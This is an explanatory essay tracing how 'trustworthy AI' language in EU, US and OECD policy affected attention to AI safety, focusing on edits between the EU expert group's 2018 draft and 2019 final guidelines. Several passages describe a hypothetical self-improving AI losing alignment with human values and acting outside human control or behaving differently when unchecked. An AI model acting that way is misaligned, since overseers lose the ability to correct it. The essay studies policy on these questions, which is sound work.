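# "Trustworthy AI" and "AI safety" in EU, US and OECD policy documents since 2018

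## What the terms mean and what displacement would look like

"Trustworthy AI" is a policy term for AI that meets a stated list of conditions. Advisers to the European Union made it central to EU policy in December 2018. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in May 2019, and US federal agencies began using it that year, often alongside the related terms "human-centric AI" and "responsible AI". "AI safety" is a looser label. Some people use it to mean preventing ordinary accidents with AI products. Others use it mainly for the danger that people lose control of very capable systems, or that such systems help cause a catastrophe. The question is whether the language of trustworthy AI displaced AI safety concerns from official documents, and what either vocabulary made it possible to measure.

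Wording matters in policy because once a problem has a name, policymakers can define it, test for it, fund work on it and finally impose a legal duty to address it. Transparency went through several of these steps in Europe. In June 2018, the European Commission brought together 52 specialists as the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence ("the expert group"). In April 2019, the expert group made transparency one of seven requirements for AI and wrote checklist questions for it. Organisations tried out the questions between June and December 2019, and the finished self-assessment list appeared in July 2020. The Commission describes the seven requirements as a guide to its legislation on AI.

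The choice of term also affects which research gets funded. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) traces a series of programmes at the US National Science Foundation, from Trusted Computing in 2001 to Cyber Trust in 2004 and Trustworthy Computing in 2007. In October 2019 the foundation made "Trustworthy AI" one of six themes for its new national AI institutes and stressed reliability, explainability, privacy and fairness. A project on fairness clearly fit that theme, but a researcher who wanted to study how people keep control of advanced AI would have had to argue that the project belonged there.

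### Where the three words came from

Different issuers set different conditions for trustworthy AI. The best-known list is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the final text by its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Under these guidelines, AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and must meet seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety". The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published four months earlier, set only two conditions, ethical purpose and technical robustness. Some commenters objected that trust belongs between persons and makes no sense for a machine. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), by the lawyer who coordinated the group, reports its answer that the term covers the people and processes around a system as well as the system.

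The adjective "trustworthy" comes from computer security. Wing dates the start of this usage to a 1999 report of the US National Academies, *Trust in Cyberspace*. In January 2002, after computer viruses had embarrassed the industry, Bill Gates told Microsoft staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He wanted computing to be "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony". His memo had headings for availability, security and privacy, but not for safety. In 2020 Wing listed safety ("Does the system do no harm?") as one of six properties that "trustworthy" had come to mean in computing, and added seven more for AI, including fairness, accountability and transparency, for a total of thirteen.

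Wing focuses mainly on formal verification, in which an engineer proves mathematically that a model M has a property P. For machine learning, Wing adds the data D and writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model has the property given certain assumptions about the data. The method gives a guarantee only if someone can state P formally, and Wing warns that this may never be possible for ethics and transparency. An engineer can formalize "small changes to the image do not change the answer" much more easily than "people will still be able to correct this system's successors".

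"Responsible AI" refers to the conduct of those who build and use AI, and the term is common in company and government guidance. In Europe, the word "responsible" already had a history in research policy. *An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) is an insiders' account of that history; von Schomberg worked at the Commission. After mad cow disease, dioxins in poultry and the fight over genetically modified crops, the Commission wanted to win back public trust in science. By 2005 it was writing about the "responsible development" of nanotechnology. In May 2011 it invited academics and officials to Brussels to help define "responsible research and innovation", a phrase few of them had heard. Von Schomberg's definition from that year describes a process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other", so that new products are ethically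 acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

The idea then appeared throughout Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020. Owen and colleagues call it a move from governing risk to governing innovation. Earlier programmes had mostly assessed the ethics and dangers of new technologies, whereas Horizon 2020 was also meant to steer research towards public goals. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations* traces the Commission's emphasis on public engagement in AI to the same programme. The word "responsible" therefore already referred to a wide agenda when it entered AI policy, and risk was only part of that agenda.

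Human-centric AI is AI developed and used to serve human values, rights and well-being, not as an end in itself. The idea grew out of human-centred design, which was about usability. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) says human-centred design has been a theme of the main conference on human-computer interaction since 1983. According to a standard from ISO (1999), the international standards body, the approach could raise productivity, cut training costs and leave users more satisfied. The later standard, ISO 9241-210, aims for systems that are "usable and useful", as quoted in IEEE's *Human Centered*.

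Policy writers took the term "human-centric" from design and broadened its meaning. *Human-centricity in AI governance* distinguishes the designers' sense from the sense in national strategies, where the term mainly refers to a set of ethical and human-rights principles. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations* finds no single meaning even within the EU's own strategy papers. The term spread despite this vagueness. *We're only human after all* counts 1,657 works on human-centred AI in the Scopus database, most of them from 2019 or later. An AI system beyond anyone's control would clearly not be human-centric in the policy sense, but a usability test would not detect the problem because it is designed on the assumption that the user is in charge.

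### Two meanings of "safety"

Product safety means protecting people from injury or damage caused by a faulty or misused product. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is hard or impossible.

Wing cites an experiment in which graffiti on a stop sign kept an image classifier from recognizing it. In a driverless car, that is a product fault. The car has a known purpose, the error has a likely victim, and engineers can measure and reduce the error rate. Loss of control need not involve a defect at the time of sale. In a footnote to its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI considered an AI that builds more powerful successors without supervision, and wrote that it "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". Each version could pass its accuracy tests, and the harm would come from a later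 version's goals.

This is why a text can discuss product safety at length without mentioning loss of control. Wing's paper, for example, lists safety as a property and discusses how to prove it for a car among pedestrians, and its other examples are road signs, skin lesions, court risk scores and hiring software. In its summary of the 2019 guidelines, the European Commission explains safety as having a fall-back plan in case something goes wrong, together with accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The separate requirement of human oversight comes nearer to loss of control, since it calls for a human in command. The number of times "safety" appears in such a document is therefore weak evidence of whether it addresses loss of control.

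Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Where a law defines the term, that law's threshold applies. Catastrophic risk overlaps with loss of control, but either can exist without the other. Someone could use a fully controlled system to help make a pathogen, and operators could lose control of a system that then does only minor damage.

### Who writes the documents, and with what force

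The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then adopt. The OECD issues recommendations that governments endorse but that have no legal force. In the United States, the White House publishes strategies and issues executive orders, which direct federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and frameworks that companies can choose to follow.

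Most of what these bodies have written on AI is guidance, which a company can ignore without penalty. Binding law creates duties and gives an authority power to enforce them. The expert group's draft included a notice that it was not legally binding and not an official Commission document, and Smuha adds that expert groups have no power to make binding rules. Some commenters suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary ethics to keep regulation away. Smuha rejects the charge with some justification, since in June 2019 the same group advised the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Removing a sentence from guidance doesn't take away anyone's legal rights, but it can still matter because legislators often start from existing guidance.

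The main binding text, the EU's AI Act of 2024, defines two terms relevant to catastrophe and control. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models.

| Date | Issuer | Document | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*; first national AI research plan | Guidance |
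| April 2018 | European Commission | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* | Strategy |
| December 2018 | Expert group | Draft ethics guidelines | Guidance |
| February 2019 | White House | Order on American leadership in AI | Binds federal agencies |
| April 2019 | Expert group | Final ethics guidelines | Guidance |
| May 2019 | OECD | Recommendation on AI (new version May 2024) | Guidance |
| June 2019 | White House | Second national AI research plan | Guidance |
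| July 2020 | Expert group | Self-assessment list | Guidance |
| December 2020 | White House | Order on trustworthy AI in the federal government | Binds federal agencies |
| April 2021 | European Commission | Proposal for the AI Act | Draft law |
| September 2021 | EU and US | Pittsburgh statement of the Trade and Technology Council | Political commitment |
| January 2023 | NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary |
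| May 2023 | White House | Third national AI research plan | Guidance |
| October 2023 | White House | Order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Bound federal agencies until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration | Political commitment |
| June 2024 | EU | AI Act | Binding law |
| July 2025 | White House | *America's AI Action Plan* | Strategy |
| February 2026 | Governments at the New Delhi summit | AI Impact Summit declaration | Political commitment |

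### Four signs of displacement

Displacement means that one vocabulary takes the place of another. A reader can look for it in four forms:

- Deletion: a passage present in one version of a text is missing from the next. Responsible research and innovation had six official "keys" in 2014 and later five, because "governance" seemed too hard to put into a work programme.
- Demotion: a passage survives in a less prominent place. Suppose that a paragraph on runaway AI moves from the body of a strategy to a footnote.
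- Absorption: a topic that stood alone becomes one item under another term. "Safety" was a requirement of its own in the expert group's draft, and in the final text it shares a heading with technical robustness.
- Lack of follow-through: a word stays in the text, but no test, duty or budget goes with it. Suppose that a preface mentions catastrophic risk and the checklist at the back has no question about it.

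None of these proves displacement. Editors cut for length, and committees cut what they cannot agree on. The expert group's draft promoted "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", and the group widened this after commenters found it too narrow. That change is not evidence that a rival vocabulary displaced Europe as a topic. Absorption into a larger heading can even help a topic if that heading has funding.

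A case for displacement must also show that the topic had a place beforehand, that the new words arrived before or together with its decline, and that there is some reason to connect the two. Earlier versions and word counts can help with the first two points. Evidence for the connection comes from testimony by people who were present at the discussions and from discourse analysis, the study of how the wording of texts frames problems, assigns roles and excludes alternatives.

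### Rival readings

Those who believe that the new terms displaced safety can cite the purpose of trust language, which is to encourage people to use the technology. The expert group argued in its draft that trustworthy AI would generate user trust and so speed up adoption. Gates reasoned similarly in 2002 that new features would be worth nothing unless customers trusted the software. A warning that humanity might lose control of AI does not fit well in a document with that purpose. And once "safety" is listed as a requirement, a busy official may well assume that someone has dealt with it.

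The opposite view is that trustworthy AI absorbed safety and kept it. Wing's history partly supports this, since the vocabulary of trust had no heading for safety in 2002 but had one by 2020. Under the broader term, safety also gained checklists and a route into legislation, which it might never have got as a separate and more controversial topic. But the lists mostly contain product safety, so trustworthy AI may have kept safety in that sense but not in the other.

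Loss of control may also never have had a secure place in the text from which it could be displaced. Smuha reports that the expert group argued about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, until the last hour of its last meeting before adoption. Members widely accepted that long-term risks should be assessed but disagreed over whether this was one of them, and the split often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society. The group had to adopt its text by consensus, which favours undisputed passages, so on this account the disputed passage might have fared no better under a different title.

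The safety vocabulary also describes some harms poorly. Wing opens with risk scores in US courts that were biased against Black people and recruiting tools that were biased against women. These were not accidents or catastrophes, and officials who think only in those terms have few words for them, or for the slow, subtle social changes that Smuha expects from AI. If that is right, the trustworthy vocabulary filled a gap, and a critic who counts only mentions of catastrophe will mistake a wider agenda for a narrower one.

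These accounts lead to different expectations. If displacement happened, passages on loss of control should become rarer as the word "trustworthy" spreads. If trustworthy AI absorbed the topic and preserved it, the checklists and laws should contain some test or duty for it. If the topic was never well established, texts from before December 2018 should also contain little about it. If the safety vocabulary leaves out some harms, documents that lead with safety should contain little about discrimination and surveillance. More than one of these accounts can be true, and the answer may differ between the EU and the US.

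## The EU guidelines: the 2018 draft and the 2019 final text

The expert group published its draft guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The draft drew more than 500 public comments, by the European Commission's count. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, found many of the same core elements in "a more streamlined conceptual framework". That description fits most of the document, but the final version omits most of the draft's passage on long-term risk.

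### The passage on long-term risk

The draft's first chapter ended with five "critical concerns", the last of which, section 5.5, was headed "Potential longer-term concerns". That section opened with a notice that the subject had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on it.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI reasoned that the AI of 2018 worked only in particular domains and needed trained people to specify its targets. But it could conceive of longer-term developments that seemed very unlikely but could do very great harm. It said a sensible risk assessment would keep these in view and "invest resources into minimizing epistemic indeterminacy about long-term risks", that is, pay for research to reduce the uncertainty.

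The group gave three examples and explained each in a footnote. The first was artificial consciousness, which could create large amounts of suffering in machines and which laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build. The second was an artificial moral agent, a system that reaches its own moral judgments and acts on them, which would make it harder to keep humans responsible. The third was a general AI that improves itself without supervision.

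In footnote 20, which covered this last case, the group warned that such a system might lose alignment with human values as it builds its successors, because nothing guarantees that each new system will keep the goals of the one before ("goal-permanence"). The group added that the AI systems of the day did not have this problem. This warning, in a footnote from the start, is the draft's clearest statement about loss of control.

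In the final text, the group cut the section to a short paragraph. After a similar opening, the group observes that one can hypothesize certain long-term concerns and asks for regular assessments of them, because their impact could be high and their development is uncertain. It moved the names of the scenarios to footnote 76, adding superintelligence and "transformative AI" to the list and remarking that many people consider such scenarios unrealistic.

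| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios named in the main text | Scenarios named only in footnote 76, with the remark that many think them unrealistic | Demotion |
| Warning that self-improving AI might lose alignment with human values | None | Deletion |
| Explanations of artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents | None | Deletion |
| Call to invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Request for regular assessments | Deletion, with a weaker request in its place |
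| Statements that the concerns are speculative and their probability perhaps very low | None | Deletion |
| Probability of a "black swan" is "not computable" | Probability is open to estimation, with high uncertainty | Rewording |

The missing warning matters most, because the final version mentions that some people worry about artificial general intelligence but not what they think would go wrong. The request for regular assessments is also vague, since the group did not say who should carry them out, how often, or with what money. The draft had not named a sum or a funder either.

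Critics described the change in stronger terms than the text supports. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported that all that remained was "a hint hidden in a footnote". Only the scenarios were reduced to a footnote, and the general concern kept its heading and paragraph in the main text. A commentary reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* goes further and accuses the group of ignoring long-term risks. The group did not ignore them, since it asked for regular assessments, but critics could fairly object that it told nobody to act.

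Some of the edits made long-term concerns look more respectable. The December 2018 draft called these concerns "by their very nature speculative", a phrase that the April 2019 final text omits. The footnote on black swans, meaning rare events with a very large impact, also changed. The draft said that the probability of such an event "is not computable using scientific methods", while the final text says that people can estimate it, but typically only with high uncertainty.

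The difference affects how an official can assess the risk. A standard risk assessment multiplies the probability of an event, p, by the size of the harm, H. If nobody can estimate p, even roughly, nobody can calculate the expected harm, and the case for spending money rests on precaution alone. If experts can place p between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of 100, but an official can compare it with other risks and watch whether the range narrows. The new footnote therefore fits well with the request for regular assessments and is hard to read as an attempt to play the subject down.

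### From ten requirements to seven

The requirements were the practical core of both versions, and the long-term passage was never part of them. The draft had ten, listed in alphabetical order "to stress the equal importance of all requirements", and the final text has seven.

| Draft requirements | Final requirement |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
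| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Data governance; respect for privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| None | Societal and environmental well-being |

The group merged eight requirements into four pairs, kept two as they were and added one. Safety lost its own heading, which is absorption, but so did privacy and non-discrimination. The headings alone are poor evidence of displacement. If the merger showed that the group cared less about safety, it would show the same about privacy, and there is no sign that European institutions lost interest in privacy in 2019. The wording under the headings is better evidence of whether safety was displaced.

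The draft's "Safety" section had four sentences. In it, the High-Level Expert Group on AI defined safety as ensuring that a system does its intended job without physically injuring its users or damaging resources or the environment. The group also called for a process to assess risks and for "formal mechanisms" to "measure and guide the adaptability of AI systems", that is, to keep track of how a system changes as it learns. After the merger, the final text kept the definition and the risk process in a paragraph on fall-back plans and general safety. It dropped the sentence on adaptability, which had come closest to the worry about systems that change beyond what their makers intended.

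But the merged paragraph also adds that the level of safety measures should depend on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on the system's capabilities. Under the new text, developers should prepare and test safety measures in advance where the system, or even the process of developing it, poses particularly high risks. The draft's entry on safety did not link precautions to capability or cover danger during development. The new sentences would apply to a very capable general system as well as to a medical device. On this point, the final text gives safety researchers more support than the draft did.

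The requirement on human oversight also lost some material and gained some. The draft had a separate entry on the governance of AI autonomy, with a long footnote that sorted systems into five levels. At the lowest level, developers write the system's whole model of its task into the code. At the highest, the machine has to understand rules and conventions, which the group thought would need some kind of legal framework, including international conventions. Systems with more autonomy required more testing. The group also wrote that AI systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". Engineers train many systems by telling them whether they did well, and people can check fewer results as the tasks become longer or more numerous. How a system behaves when nobody checks is one of the main questions in AI safety research. The final text omits both the sentence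 about sparser feedback and the five levels.

In their place, the group described three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, a person takes part in the design and monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it. The group also changed the testing rule, so that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it. This is arguably better than the draft's rule, since a system with little autonomy may still work too fast for anyone to follow. However, all three arrangements assume that a person is able to intervene, which is not true of the system discussed in footnote 20 of the draft.

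One new requirement, societal and environmental well-being, could in principle have covered long-term risk. In its summary, the European Commission writes that AI systems should benefit all human beings, "including future generations", and concludes that AI should be sustainable and environmentally friendly. It doesn't mention the possibility that AI itself might endanger those generations.

### From two components to three

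The definition of trustworthy AI grew from two components to three because the group separated legal compliance from "ethical purpose" and made it its own component. The group also widened robustness to cover a system's social environment as well as its engineering.

Adding conditions did not bring more guidance on each of them. The group stated that its guidelines would not deal explicitly with the lawful component and would concentrate on the ethical and robust ones. *Algorithmic accountability*, a paper by the digital rights organisation Access Now, praised the ethical framework but complained that the guidelines "entirely omit the legal component" and missed at least one key issue of robustness. Law was hardly a fringe or embarrassing subject for the group, yet the guidelines included it in their definition without covering it in the text. The lack of further guidance on a topic therefore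 does not by itself show that anyone wanted to suppress it.

The group also cut the number of ethical principles from five to four. The draft's principles were to do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, and operate transparently. The group dropped the duty to do good and reworded the others. In December it had promised tailored assessment lists for medical diagnosis, driving, insurance premiums, and police profiling, but the final text has none of these. Given these other changes, the cuts to section 5.5 look less like an isolated event.

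### The other critical concerns

The long-term passage is most fairly compared with the other four critical concerns, which appeared beside it and had the same editors. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had recorded disagreement about all five. In the draft, they were in the chapter on ethical purpose, before the requirements. In the final document, they are near the end, after the assessment list and a set of examples of the good that AI can do. The move demoted the passages on face recognition and autonomous weapons as much as the one on superintelligence.

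The draft's section on identification was headed "Identification without Consent" and set a default rule that people should be assumed not to have consented to automatic identification where the law does not clearly justify it. The final text changed the heading to refer to identifying and tracking individuals, and weakened the section by dropping the default rule. However, it also added a stronger requirement that existing law clearly warrant any use of such technology.

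Citizen scoring means that an authority gives people marks for their general conduct or character. The draft's passage on it covered scoring by public authorities, and the final version also covers private companies. But the group removed a flat prohibition from the chapter on fundamental rights, where the draft had stated that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The corresponding paragraph in the final text contains only a general statement that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these need protection. The group made this change even though scoring was a question of rights, which were meant to be central to trustworthy AI.

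The passage on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, became more critical. The group removed the draft's concession that such weapons can reduce collateral damage, "e.g. saving selectively children". It kept the warning about an "uncontrollable arms race" and its support for the European Parliament's resolution of September 2018, which called for a common and legally binding position. The group therefore kept almost all of a passage about machines escaping human control where those machines were weapons that governments were already developing. The passage on the fourth concern, AI that people mistake for a human being, changed little.

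The comparison supports only the claim that the editing weakened several strong statements and went furthest on long-term risk, the topic that members had found most controversial. Long-term risk lost its explanations, and it is the only one of the five topics that the group said many people find unrealistic.

### Whether loss of control had a place to lose

EU documents mentioned loss of control before the expert group existed, though never very firmly. The most important example is the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. In the first draft, from May 2016, the responsible member, Mady Delvaux, warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. She added that if people did not prepare for this, it might challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and even to ensure its survival. Parliament adopted only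 the first part of this warning, saying that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

That deletion closely resembles the one in the guidelines, but it happened almost two years before the group published anything about trustworthy AI, so Members of Parliament apparently did not need the new vocabulary to remove a sentence about the survival of the species. They kept some practical demands. They considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times, and the model licence for robot designers attached to the resolution included a request for kill switches.

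In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, issued a statement on AI, robotics and autonomous systems with nine basic principles. The statement divided safety into the external safety of users and their surroundings, the reliability of the system, including its resistance to hacking, and emotional safety in interactions between people and machines. It also called for meaningful human control. None of the three kinds of safety covers a system that designs its own successors.

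The Commission's April 2018 strategy had three pillars, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI summarised as more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission gave liability and biased decisions as examples of new legal and ethical questions.

The expert group took its five draft principles from AI4People. That project had reviewed 36 existing principles, along with those of the European Group on Ethics, and sorted them under a few broad headings. The 36 included the 2017 Asilomar principles, sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks. These called for strict safety and control measures for self-improving AI, and for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. AI4People placed such demands under "do no harm". When the expert group explained what "do no harm" meant,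 it wrote about discrimination, manipulation, data protection, vulnerable people and the environment. The Asilomar demands had thus been lost under a broader heading before the group began to edit its draft.

On this evidence, EU texts before December 2018 covered loss of control only briefly, in a sentence of a non-binding resolution and in a general demand for human control. Section 5.5 of the draft went further by describing how control might fail and calling for funding to study the question. The EU's fullest statement on the subject up to then was therefore in a document about trustworthy AI. The final guidelines returned the topic to roughly its 2017 prominence.

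### The wording after 2019

The seven requirements were the most widely reused part of the guidelines. The Commission endorsed them in a communication on the day of publication, and it later wrote on its page about the group that the group's guidelines and policy recommendations "shaped the concept of Trustworthy AI". Officials could reuse a list of requirements in later texts, but they had less use for a paragraph near the end of the document that called for assessments without specifying who should do them.

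The Commission's White Paper on AI, a document that sets out policy options before a law, followed on 19 February 2020. The White Paper proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification. Several of these come directly from the guidelines. Human oversight includes the ability to intervene in real time and switch a system off, for example with a stop button in a driverless car. Identification, which had been one of the five critical concerns, received its own proposed requirement, but long-term risk did not. The White Paper did not cover military AI.

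The Commission also addressed safety in a separate report, published the same day, on the safety and liability implications of AI, the internet of things and robotics. The European Parliament (2022) was still citing it two years later. The report mainly covered product safety and compensation, so official attention to safety in that sense grew, while the other sense had no document of its own.

Researchers who worried about extreme risks accepted the vocabulary of trust. In June 2020, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues welcomed the Commission's plan for "an ecosystem of trust to ensure trustworthy, safe and beneficial uses of AI". Their *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* was published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They may have been polite for tactical reasons, as respondents to consultations often are, but they evidently thought they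 could pursue their concerns within the Commission's framework, and they included "safe" in their description of it.

Parliament continued to write about control. Its report on the ethics of AI cited both its robotics resolution and the expert group's guidelines (European Parliament, 2020). In the legal journal *eucrim*, Wahl listed people's ability to retrieve control over AI "at any time" among the proposal's main features. The proposal calls this a "human-centric and human-made approach". Members adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). In December the Legal Affairs Committee asked for meaningful human control that would let people "correct or disable" AI systems (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*).

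Members of Parliament made these demands in human-centric language, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of displacement. The demands are also weaker than what the draft's footnote 20 would require. A right to switch a system off is useful only if the switch works and someone notices in time that it should be used. The footnote described the danger that a system might change its goals over several generations without supervision, and a legal text that only requires a switch does not address how anyone would notice.

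### What a comparison of versions can establish

Comparing the draft with the final text shows that the group removed words, and it rules out some explanations, such as lack of space. The April text says more about existing legislation and about conflicts between ethical requirements, as Inside Privacy noted, and keeping footnote 20 would have taken a few lines.

The new vocabulary can't directly explain the change either. Both versions have "trustworthy AI" in the title, and it was already the group's "north star" in December, when section 5.5 was at its longest. The term alone did not prevent the group from writing about self-improving AI or require it to stop. A defender of the displacement claim would have to argue instead that the purpose of trust language gives authors a reason to remove whatever might alarm people. The disappearance of the ban on government scoring would fit that argument,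 but the harsher passage on autonomous weapons would not.

The remaining explanations all predict the same text. Members might have cut the passage because they sincerely thought superintelligence a fantasy or feared that mentioning it would scare off investors, or a chair might have cut it to get everyone's agreement before a deadline. The draft had specifically asked for public comments on section 5.5, so the responses may also have played a part. Telling these motives apart would require the comments themselves, the versions that circulated between December and April, or accounts from people who took part in the discussions.

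## What members of the EU expert group say about the changes

About ten members of the expert group and its coordinator, Nathalie Smuha, have spoken or written publicly about its work. Several describe pressure to remove material, in two separate disputes. The first was over "red lines", a list of uses of AI that Europe should forbid. Two members say that industry representatives had the term removed, and the list was gone by the time the draft appeared in December 2018. The second was over the passage on long-term risk, which the group cut between December and April. The reported objectors to that passage were academics. Critics often treat the two disputes as one story about industry, although only the second is directly about loss of control.

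### The members and their interests

In April 2019 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, reported that 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With lobbying associations included, industry had 26 members, half the group. Only four members specialised in ethics. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, gave similar figures in slides that the European Parliament published.

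Later counts differ, partly because the membership changed. Thierry Breton (2022), then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said the Commission had filled vacancies from a reserve list. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a total of 56, which probably includes people who served at different times.

| Count | Total | Industry | Academia | Civil society and public bodies |
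|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides, 2019 | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 |
| EUobserver, 2022 | 56 | 26 | 21 | 9 |
| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 | 17 | 10 |

Industry was the largest bloc in the group by every count but held no more than half the seats. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought it too dominant. She pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation said that his organisation got a seat only when a subsidiary union gave up its place. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, called the group very diverse.

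Smuha replies that the size of each bloc mattered little because the group had to adopt its text by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views. But a consensus rule also gives power to anyone willing to walk out, and both disputes reportedly involved a threat to leave. No member wrote a dissenting opinion, although they could have. Their signatures are still weak evidence of agreement because, according to the first page of the guidelines, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

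### The red lines

Metzinger says he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. They held several workshops and proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to EUobserver, Ala-Pietilä then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger says industry members had threatened to quit the group if the word stayed.

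Pachl also blames industry, and says Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to AlgorithmWatch. In a later WIRED article, available as the Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, she defended the group's work as balanced and said the aim was to avoid misuse without stopping European innovation.

Documents confirm part of this account. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, mentions an earlier leaked draft with a list of "Red Lines", meaning applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the December draft, the group called such uses "critical concerns" instead. Microsoft's Cornelia Kutterer welcomed the choice of "concerns" over "red lines" in a public comment. The claim that industry members forced the change still depends on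 Metzinger's and Pachl's accounts.

Metzinger goes too far when he says that the guidelines contain no non-negotiable principles. Smuha points out that, under the final text, some rights, including human dignity, are absolute, and developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledges the second point in his own slides. But he did lose something of practical value, because a regulator can establish whether a company sells a citizen-scoring system far more easily than whether its product respects human dignity.

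The group did not accept every industry proposal. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the European text, the group refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told EUobserver that nothing was wrong with Google's guidelines themselves, but that the company's practice had made people angry.

Of the uses on Metzinger's list, only autonomous weapons raise concerns about machines acting outside human control. The others concern surveillance, deception and civil rights, which trustworthy AI was supposed to cover. Members therefore weakened the trustworthy AI agenda itself, so the episode is poor evidence that this agenda displaced safety.

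### The passage on long-term risk

Metzinger and others had used the passage to warn that AI systems might become independent, conscious or capable of their own moral judgments. Metzinger, a philosopher of mind who works on consciousness, conceded to AlgorithmWatch that such scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. AlgorithmWatch reported that two other members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document, but it did not name a source or quote either of them.

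Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that true artificial intelligence is logically possible but utterly implausible, because nobody has any idea how to begin building it. He also thought that worrying about it distracted rich societies from real evils. The essay appeared two years before the expert group existed, so he did not invent this view to help industry with the guidelines.

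Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, was one of Floridi's co-authors on AI4People. That project supplied the five ethical principles in the draft by the expert group (AI HLEG). Floridi draws on AI4People when he sorts the dangers of AI into misuse, overuse and underuse. All three describe what people do with AI, so a system that improves itself and changes its own goals does not fit easily into any of them. This may help explain why someone could take AI ethics very seriously and still see no place for such a system in the guidelines.

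A month after the guidelines were published, Floridi answered several critics, including Metzinger, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He defended the guidelines against the charges that they were weak and too general, but did not mention long-term risk or a threat to withdraw. He later answered EUobserver's questions about his funding, and the resulting article does not mention the threat either.

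Floridi's funding is relevant because his objection could reflect the industry's interests. Google and Microsoft financed his laboratory at Oxford, and in 2019 he joined a Google advisory council on AI that the company cancelled about a week after announcing it. Floridi says that funders have no influence on his research or advice. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto, who studies corporate lobbying, says that academics who are critical of big technology companies are less likely to seek their money, so funding can make one view more common without changing anyone's mind. It isn't obvious that doubts about general AI served Google, since its laboratory DeepMind openly hoped to build it. But Google might still have preferred a text that did not call this goal dangerous.

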